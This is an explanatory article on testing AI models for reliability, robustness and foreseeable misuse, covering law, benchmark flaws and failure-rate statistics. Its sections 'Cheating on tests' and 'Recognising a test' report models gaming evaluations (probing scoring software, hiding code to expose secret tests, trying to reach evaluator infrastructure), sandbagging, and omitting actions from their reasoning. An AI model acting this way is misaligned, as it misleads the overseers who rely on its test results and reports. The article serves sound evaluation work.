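# Testing AI models for reliability and robustness, and reducing harm from foreseeable misuse

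## What reliability, robustness and foreseeable misuse mean

Reliability testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model measures how dependably the model does the job it is given. Robustness testing measures how much of that performance remains when the inputs, the connected software or the surroundings change. Developers also try to predict how people will use a model in ways that nobody intended, and to make those uses less harmful. The vocabulary comes mostly from reliability engineering and product safety, which are much older than AI, and European Union law now defines some of the terms.

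AI models need this testing more than ordinary software does. Programmers write ordinary software as rules that a reviewer can read, whereas a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, gets its behaviour from training on an enormous body of text. Nobody can work out what it will do with a given request by inspecting its billions of numerical parameters, so the people responsible for it have to run it to find out.

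### A refund agent and four things that go wrong

Suppose an online electronics shop puts an agent on its website. An agent is a model that uses tools to act over several steps instead of only answering. This one reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, checks them against the shop's 30-day return policy, and sends refunds through a payment service. Four things happen in its first week.

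- A customer asks to return headphones that she bought 20 days ago. The agent refuses because, it tells her, the return period is over. An hour earlier it had refunded another customer in exactly the same position.
- The payment service slows down one evening. It pays a refund but confirms too late, the agent treats the silence as a failure and sends the refund again, and the customer receives the money twice.
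- A customer mentions that his new charger smells of burning and asks whether he can leave it plugged in overnight until the replacement comes. The shop set the agent up to handle returns. It answers anyway, and tells him that this should be fine.
- A man reports that a parcel never arrived when it is sitting on his kitchen table. He gets his refund and repeats the trick from thirty other accounts.

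The headphones refusal is a failure of reliability, which means performing as required, run after run, under stated conditions of use. It happened in an ordinary conversation, and it also shows poor consistency because the same task had two outcomes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a real case of this kind heard by a Canadian tribunal, the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares.

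Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite that case in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They would count it as a failure if the agent granted a correct refund but read a stranger's order history on the way, because their definition includes privacy breaches and unauthorised actions even where the outcome is right. They would count it as a success if the agent lacked the information it needed and passed the customer to a human. The failure rate is the share of uses, from a stated population of uses, in which the model fails. Two shops could therefore run the same agent on the same conversations and honestly report different failure rates if they defined failure differently.

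The double refund is a robustness failure because the agent handled refunds well until a tool behaved unexpectedly. It would be a reliability failure if the shop had listed slow payments among the normal conditions of use. Official guidance also draws the boundary between the two in different places. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, which sets testing rules for Australian government bodies, puts simulated edge cases and extreme conditions under reliability. A reader comparing two test reports therefore learns more from the conditions each one lists than from whether its score is labelled reliability or robustness.

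The charger question and the parcel fraud both fall outside the intended use, meaning the purposes and conditions for which the supplier offers the product. Both are also foreseeable, because people who return a faulty charger will ask whether it is dangerous, and some people cheat shops. Both are therefore foreseeable misuse, though only the man with the parcel meant harm. A customer who mistypes her order number is using the agent for its intended purpose but has made a mistake, which engineers call a use error.

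### The model and the system built around it

A developer trained and released the model. The shop, as deployer, built it into a product by adding instructions, access to the order database, a connection to the payment service and a route to human staff. The model is one part of that system, and the four incidents have causes in different parts of the system.

The problem with the headphones could well be that the model reasons badly about dates. An engineer can prevent the double refund without changing the model, by giving every refund a unique number and having the payment service reject repeats. The fraud is hard to catch within a single conversation because each claim looks plausible. The shop has the records that link the thirty accounts, and the model can use them only if the shop provides them. In the charger case, the developer could have trained the model to treat a smell of burning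 as an emergency, or the shop could have told the agent to send safety questions to a person.

A system can fail even when no part looks faulty on its own. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents the procedure as current, and a technician who follows it. A test of the language model alone would very likely have missed this, so a developer's test results for a model are only weak evidence about a product that contains it. Pan and colleagues go further and say the evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. If the shop rewrites its instructions, swaps the payment service or moves to a newer model, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

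The developer still has a large share of the work, because many products are built on one model. A weakness in that model can appear in all of them, and few of the companies using it can retrain it.

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, divides the roles a little differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its authority. The electronics shop could well be both a provider and a deployer.

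### Foreseeable misuse in product-safety law

Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but can arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the way the system interacts with other systems, whether or not those use AI.

Most of this wording is much older than the Act. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards better known as Guide 51, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) has nearly the same definition, taken from the guide's 1999 edition. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* explains that the European Machinery Directive of 2006 also used the term and required manufacturers to consider such misuse in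 their risk analysis. The Act's definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, also matches Guide 51's almost word for word.

The Act adds interaction with other systems, which covers cases that "human behaviour" alone would describe badly. For example, a customer might tell a personal AI assistant to claim money back whenever a delivery is late, and the assistant might then send the refund agent dozens of claims that no human has looked at.

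The two texts also differ slightly in how they determine intended use. ISO/IEC uses the information supplied with the product or, where there is none, generally understood patterns of usage. The Act uses the provider's instructions and technical documentation, and also its promotional and sales material. So in the charger example, if the shop's advertisement invites customers to "ask our assistant anything about your device", a question about a burning smell becomes intended use rather than misuse, and the dangerous answer becomes a reliability failure.

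These definitions don't require bad intent. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard numbered ISO 14971, includes a note to its definition that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device manufacturers, observes that many people nonetheless take "misuse" to mean malice. Its example of foreseeable misuse is a patient who shares the lancet of a blood glucose meter with family members, although the instructions specify single use. Its example of misuse that no manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen is a surgeon who uses a disposable general-surgery scalpel in experimental micro-neurosurgery.

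There is no sharp line between those examples, and the Johner Institute uses probability as the test. It also suggests that the manufacturer should treat a misuse as foreseeable once it has happened a single time. This rule is sensible for the shop, which can foresee another burning-charger conversation after the first one appears in its logs. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the rule covers nearly every misuse, since almost any use that someone can imagine will happen at least once. Foreseeability then rules out few misuses, and the developer has to rank them by likelihood and severity. Guide 51 allows for such ranking. Its goal is tolerable risk, and it warns drafters against the word "safe" because readers take it as a promise of freedom from all hazards.

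ISO/IEC also rank the remedies, with design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users might not follow instructions. For the refund agent, a payment service that cannot pay out more than the price of an order is a design measure. A filter that looks for suspicious claims is a guard. A sentence in the terms and conditions that forbids fraud is information, and it would not have stopped the man with the parcel.

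### The narrower American guidance

The best-known American guidance on misuse is much narrower. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually cited as NIST AI 800-1, covers the deliberate use of a model to harm public safety or national security and explicitly excludes accidental harm. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and suited to many tasks, and a "dual-use" one could seriously threaten security or public safety. The document's scenarios include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

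Neither misuse of the refund agent would qualify. The parcel fraud is deliberate but threatens only the shop's accounts. The charger could burn a house down, but the customer who asked about it meant no harm. A developer that followed only the American draft could therefore do careful work on weapons and never look at the bad advice its model gives worried customers. Still, there is good reason to treat deliberate misuse separately, because a careless user usually stops at the first obstacle, whereas a determined one tries another route. A warning that works on most customers may be nearly useless against an attacker. The institute also considers only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it.

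NIST AI 800-1, whose recommendations would have been voluntary, appears never to have been finalized. The institute, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the second public draft on 15 January 2025 and, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, took comments until 15 March. Five days after the release, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the draft was partly based, and the institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for the institute's guidance, lists the document only as a second public draft, but the page is marked as updated on 17 January 2025, so it doesn't show what happened later. A policy tracker's entry on the draft, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines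 on managing misuse risk*, records nothing after comments closed in March 2025, and no final version has been found.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder

The shop can describe what its agent is for on one page, but the company that trained the model cannot, because its customers use the model to draft contracts, tutor children, write software and refund headphones. No single specification covers all of these uses, and without one there is no agreed definition of failure. A developer can choose tasks and publish scores on them, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that a model's performance on one task may be weak evidence of its performance on another, even when the two look related. A claim that a model is reliable therefore has to specify the task, the users and the conditions, and often only the deployer knows them.

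Misuse has the same difficulty. The institute points out that other companies use general-purpose models in products and fields the developer never considered, so nobody can list every use and pick out the harmful ones. The harm also depends on more than the model. Someone planning an attack may need materials, equipment and skills that no chatbot supplies, and may already have a better tool. Any general-purpose model can be misused, so it is more useful for developers to ask who would misuse it, for what, and how much easier the model would make their task.

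This problem arises in European law through the phrase "intended purpose". Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, describes the concept as typical of product-safety law and an odd fit for general-purpose systems, and reports that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their terms to reduce their exposure. A longer extract of the article in CEE Legal Matters gives an example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but somebody at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Under a rule that a lawyer quoted there calls a potential "massive time bomb", the company has then changed the system's intended purpose and may unknowingly have become the legal provider of a high-risk system.

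By the reasoning of ISO/IEC Guide 51, Microsoft should still plan for the use it prohibits. Designers are expected to plan for what people are known to do, and it is easy to predict that a busy recruiter will paste CVs into an office assistant. Under the AI Act, however, the express duty to assess foreseeable misuse falls on providers of high-risk systems. A provider that defines its product to exclude the high-risk use may never come under that duty. How far regulators will accept such exclusions is unsettled.

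### What the law asks, and from when

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act set out the central duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must evaluate the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them by design where it can, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life cycle. It covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, such as the slow payment service, as well as outsiders' attempts to manipulate the system. The Act counts certain uses in hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk. An agent that refunds headphones probably falls outside the list, so the shop can use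 these articles as a model but isn't bound by them.

They also do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems embedded in other products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, starting on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. With this ban, legislators responded to a well-known misuse by acting against the product as well as the person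 misusing it.

The duties on general-purpose models started earlier, on 2 August 2025 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose effects could spread widely through the market or society. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply on top of the rules for AI systems, so a company that builds a high-risk product on its own model has to meet both.

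Congress has passed no equivalent, and the main American duties come from state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers. Both laws deal with the most severe harms and don't require developers to show that their models do ordinary jobs well.

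## Building a test of whether a model does its job

In a functional test, developers give a model tasks from its intended job and count how many it completes correctly. A benchmark is a published collection of such tasks with a fixed scoring method. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, divides the work into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Mistakes at any stage can make a score wrong, and audits of several popular benchmarks have traced many apparent model failures to faults in the tests.

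### Stating the required behaviour

Before the electronics shop can test its refund agent, it has to write down what the agent must do. "Handle returns well" is too vague to score. A usable version might require the agent to refund the price of the order once if the customer returns the item within 30 days, refuse otherwise, disclose nothing about other customers, and pass the case to staff when information is missing.

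The shop also has to be careful about what it calls the score. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. For agents, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) breaks this into two conditions. Task validity means that a model succeeds at the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the test records a pass if and only if the model succeeded. If every customer in the shop's test is honest, the test lacks task validity as a measure of resistance to fraud, since a gullible agent could pass it. If the grader only searches the agent's last message for the words "refund sent", the test lacks outcome validity, because an agent can write those words without sending anything.

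The published benchmark closest to the refund agent is τ-bench (tau-bench), from the company Sierra. In its 50 airline tasks, an agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether a good score means that an agent could do the job in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. In 13 tasks where the customer pushes for an exception to the policy, they counted how often each agent gave an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo did this about four times as often, which could be expensive for an airline that chose between them by score alone.

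Software benchmarks have a similar gap. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks graded by automatic tests. Maintainers also care whether other people can read and maintain the code.

### Sampling tasks from the expected use

The shop can draw its test tasks at random from logged conversations, after removing personal details. The score then estimates the failure rate for that mix of customers, within sampling error. If engineers invented the tasks, they would probably write tidier requests than customers do, and the score would overstate the agent's reliability. A rare but dangerous case, such as the burning charger, might not appear in a random sample, so the shop needs a separate set of such cases. That set should have its own score, because a combined score wouldn't reflect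 any real population of uses.

Developers of general-purpose models rely heavily on public benchmarks, which are prone to contamination, meaning that the test items or their answers can end up in a model's training data. For example, each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes its own repair. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and the rest of the code still works. The projects and their original repairs are public, so a model may have trained on them.

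OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for leaks of the benchmark's tasks and fixes. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini reproduced parts of the fix, including line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

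To keep tasks out of training data, benchmark creators can put them behind a password or add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter out the file. The marker works only if every developer filters for it. Private tasks written by experts are safer, but they cost much more and outsiders can't easily check them.

### Fixing the tools, the prompts and the budget

A test of an agent also tests its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control program around the model). If the payment tool in the shop's test environment returns errors that the live service never sends, the agent loses marks for a fault in the environment. Kirgis and colleagues collected many such cases from agent logs. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%.

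The cap on how much computing an agent may use also matters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found that raising it changes the agent's measured capability. The right cap depends on what the test is meant to show. The shop will run its agent under a cost limit, so it should test under the same limit. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do needs a high cap.

Two trial runs can expose a broken test before it is used on a model. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. *Veritas* (2026) applied both checks to existing benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the reference solution failed the tests for 22 of 66 tasks, 10 more produced no verdict, and one environment would not build. Half the tasks were unusable in that installation, though they might work in another.

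The do-nothing check exposed a different weakness in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 24 of its airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so the database check cannot distinguish an agent that correctly declined a request from one that crashed on its first step.

### Faulty answer keys

Suppose that for 10% of the items in a test, the answer key rejects the right answer. A perfect model then scores 90%. More generally, let *f* be the share of faulty items, *a* the share of sound items that the model gets right, and *g* the share of faulty items on which it receives a pass. Then

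score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *g*

With *f* at 10% and *g* at zero, a model that really fails 1% of the time appears to fail 10.9% of the time, and one that really fails 2% appears to fail 11.8%. The second model makes twice as many mistakes, but its apparent failure rate is only slightly higher. Faulty keys therefore obscure differences most between models that are already good, which are the ones a buyer most needs to tell apart. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorised the wrong keys has a *g* of 100% and can score ten points higher than a model that answers every question correctly.

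Real answer keys are often worse than this. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) re-audited τ-bench and found that its errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on a larger set of retail tasks. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions too vague. In the retail set, a simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when several are on file. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults and refers readers to *SABER*.

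Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks in a separate audit. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy; in eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. They measured pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent completes a task five times out of five, averaged over the tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised the mean for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. By the formula above, the agents' pass^5 on the faulty tasks must have averaged 1.6%. However, the auditors began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they would probably have missed answer keys that accept incorrect work.

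*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a wrong answer key in τ²-bench. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The key required the number 1,628, which included the flights she had just cancelled, so the benchmark marked the task as failed even though the agent had made no mistakes.

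OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% were seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so correct repairs failed if they used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional work that the description left out, such as fixing two further bugs.

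OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% share of flawed problems is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It does set a minimum of about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass those, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the task did not state, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

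OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This figure is probably lower because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are so lax that they pass incomplete work.

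Lax tests matter here because the top score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, at most 531 were sound. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the auditors considered broken. So the benchmark both fails good work and passes bad or memorised work, and adding points back is not enough to correct the total.

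The problem also affects benchmarks outside agents and programming. *SALUS* (2026) audited BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries, and found that 68 of the 200 tasks it checked (34%) were wrong. Because those tasks were sampled at random from the development set of 1,534, this figure estimates the error rate of the full set. The maintainers later revised the benchmark but left 47 of the 68 wrong tasks unchanged.

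### Models as graders

Developers can verify a refund amount with an exact check, but not whether advice about a hot charger was safe, so they often ask another language model to grade answers that can't be checked exactly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found unstable verdicts in LiveMCPBench, where models both write and apply the marking criteria.

Even a fairly good grader can mislead. Suppose the refund agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. The grader wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers (45) and wrongly accepts 10% of the wrong ones (10). It reports 865 passes, which is close to the true 900. But a third of the 135 failures it reports are right answers, so an engineer who worked through them to fix the agent would waste a lot of time.

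Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing a detailed rubric and then comparing the grader's labels with human ones, on logs that nobody used to refine the rubric. The comparison should measure precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the grader flags. Someone still has to check the grader, but they argue that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the whole task. That seems right for clear-cut violations, though subtler judgements are harder even for people. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers agreed with the agents' fault categories in only 74% of cases.

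### Cheating on tests

An agent can also pass a test in a way the testers did not mean to allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, calls this cheating when the action is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The institute studied its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system while staying within set limits. Another model read the runs and labelled violations.

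All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates count all detected attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine that hosted them, or probed the scoring software. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

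More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends largely on how a developer trains its model. These were hacking tasks, so the rates may not apply to an agent that handles refunds. But a refund agent that marks a case "resolved" without resolving it would be cheating in a similar way.

Cheating can have an enormous effect on a model's score. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

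| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

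It makes sense to count cheating as failure when measuring reliability, because a shop wants its rules followed. But doing so may underestimate what a model could do at its best, since a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly.

Evaluators try to keep models from getting the answers. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent under test had no access to the test data, a separate agent computed the score with standard code, and another read each run for signs of gaming. The researchers had used pilot runs to find which shortcuts to close. Clearer rules may also help. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

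Evaluators need to read the logs because asking the model afterwards is not enough. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning a model writes while it works is also incomplete evidence. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87%. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for every capability result it publishes. It knows of no cheating that these reviews missed, but such cheating would be hard to detect.

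### Recognising a test

A model may also notice that it is taking a test. While working on a SWE-bench task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. In an April 2026 AISI experiment, an open-source agent called OpenClaw ran inside a sealed environment. Despite initial countermeasures, it identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

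Recognizing a test makes a model's score misleading only if the model then acts differently. It may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Kirgis and colleagues quote a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that too good a result in physics would bring a penalty, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". A greater worry for the shop is an agent that follows the refund policy carefully under test but is laxer with real customers. None of these examples shows how often models in ordinary products change their behavior when they recognize a test.

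Testers can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by replaying real conversations and removing giveaways such as implausible names or old dates. They can't be sure they have removed every giveaway, so the shop should also grade a random sample of live conversations by the same rules. If the agent does clearly worse in the live conversations, either the test tasks were unrepresentative or the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, and the shop needs to find out which.

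METR also wants developers not to train models against their written reasoning, because a model penalized for revealing bad intentions might learn to hide them. For the same reason, METR would not automatically welcome a future model that misbehaved much less in tests. The model might have improved or become better at avoiding detection, and METR says a traditional test before release cannot show which. Finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

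### Reporting the result

A useful report lets an outsider see what the score depends on. For the refund agent, it would include the definition of success, the source of the tasks, the exact model, prompts and tools, any limits on time or cost, and the checks on the grader. It would also explain how the shop counted refusals, timeouts and cheating. In its comment, Princeton University asks for results from several runs and warns against treating a single run as proof of reliability. It also asks whether a person will check the agent's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but far too low for an agent that works alone.

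A developer who removes faulty tasks after seeing the scores could also remove valid tasks that its model fails. Princeton HAL publishes separate results for the original airline tasks and for a cleaned set, so readers can see the effect of the exclusions.

Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs as well, because a pass or fail result alone doesn't show whether the model took a shortcut or an unsafe step. Publishing the logs in full would expose customers' data and put the answers into future training sets, so they suggest removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

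## Repeated runs and the size of a failure rate

The refund agent refused one headphone return an hour after approving another just like it. A single test of that task would have recorded a pass or a failure and missed the inconsistency, so testers run each task several times. They also need to know how far a failure rate measured on a few hundred runs could be from the true rate, and how many runs it takes to support a claim that failures are rare.

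### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest score. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time, but on commercial services it often doesn't.

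Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the difference to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A server handles many people's requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

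Course slides from UNC Charlotte report that Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical after the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results. Many engineers have blamed this variation on parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects that explanation because processing exactly the same batch twice gives the same result to the last digit.

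Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed in only 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%), always where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. But if such changes were independent, about 61% of 500-token answers would contain at least one, and a single changed token can change all the text after it. In their experiment on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two settings.

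Many of these differences only affect the wording, but some change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost vanished with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

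That precision roughly doubles the memory and computing required, so most services do without it. A developer can also miss the problem by happening to test a text length or batch size where it doesn't appear. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had no effect on texts of exactly 512 tokens, but at 256 tokens more than half of the steps showed some numerical change. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the answer to one prompt changed from token 58 onward in a batch of 8, but did not change in batches of 32 or 128.

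Removing this variation would not by itself make the refund agent more reliable. Identical requests would get identical answers, but those answers could all be wrong, and customers rarely write exactly the same words. Random sampling at temperatures above zero adds more variation, as does the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench.

### Scoring repeated runs

Two measures summarise *k* runs of a task. pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the runs are independent and the task's success rate is *p*, then

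pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

The tester calculates these for each task and averages them over the tasks. pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five versions of a repair and keep one that works. The shop can't do that with refunds because each attempt moves money, so pass^k is the better measure for its agent.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add a measure called outcome consistency. It is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

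Suppose agent A always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task 80% of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would rank them equal. The shop would much rather have A, because it can find out which requests A gets wrong and send those to staff, whereas B might fail in any conversation. A programmer with good automatic tests would prefer B, which almost always produces something usable within five attempts. The two columns also show that an overall average isn't enough to calculate pass^k, since raising 0.80 to the fifth power gives the right answer for B but a badly wrong one for A.

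Outcome consistency has to appear next to a success rate, since an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1. It also comes out too high when the tester makes only a few runs. B completes all five runs on about a third of its tasks by luck, and those tasks look perfectly consistent. If the true consistency is *C* and the tester runs each task *K* times, the average reported score is

*C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*

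For B with five runs this is 0.36 + 0.64/5, or about 0.49. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20. A tester can remove the bias by multiplying the reported score by *K*, subtracting 1 and dividing by *K* − 1. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and used the uncorrected formula, so the low consistency scores they found across 15 models were, if anything, too high.

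### Standard errors

A measured failure rate is an estimate, and its standard error gives the typical size of the sampling error. For *n* independent runs with a measured failure rate *f*,

standard error = √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

If the refund agent fails 12 of 300 independent conversations, its measured failure rate is 4%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from roughly 1.8% to 6.2%. When failures are few, the true interval is lopsided, so the tester should calculate it exactly. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 is a measured rate of 0.1%, and an exact method used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

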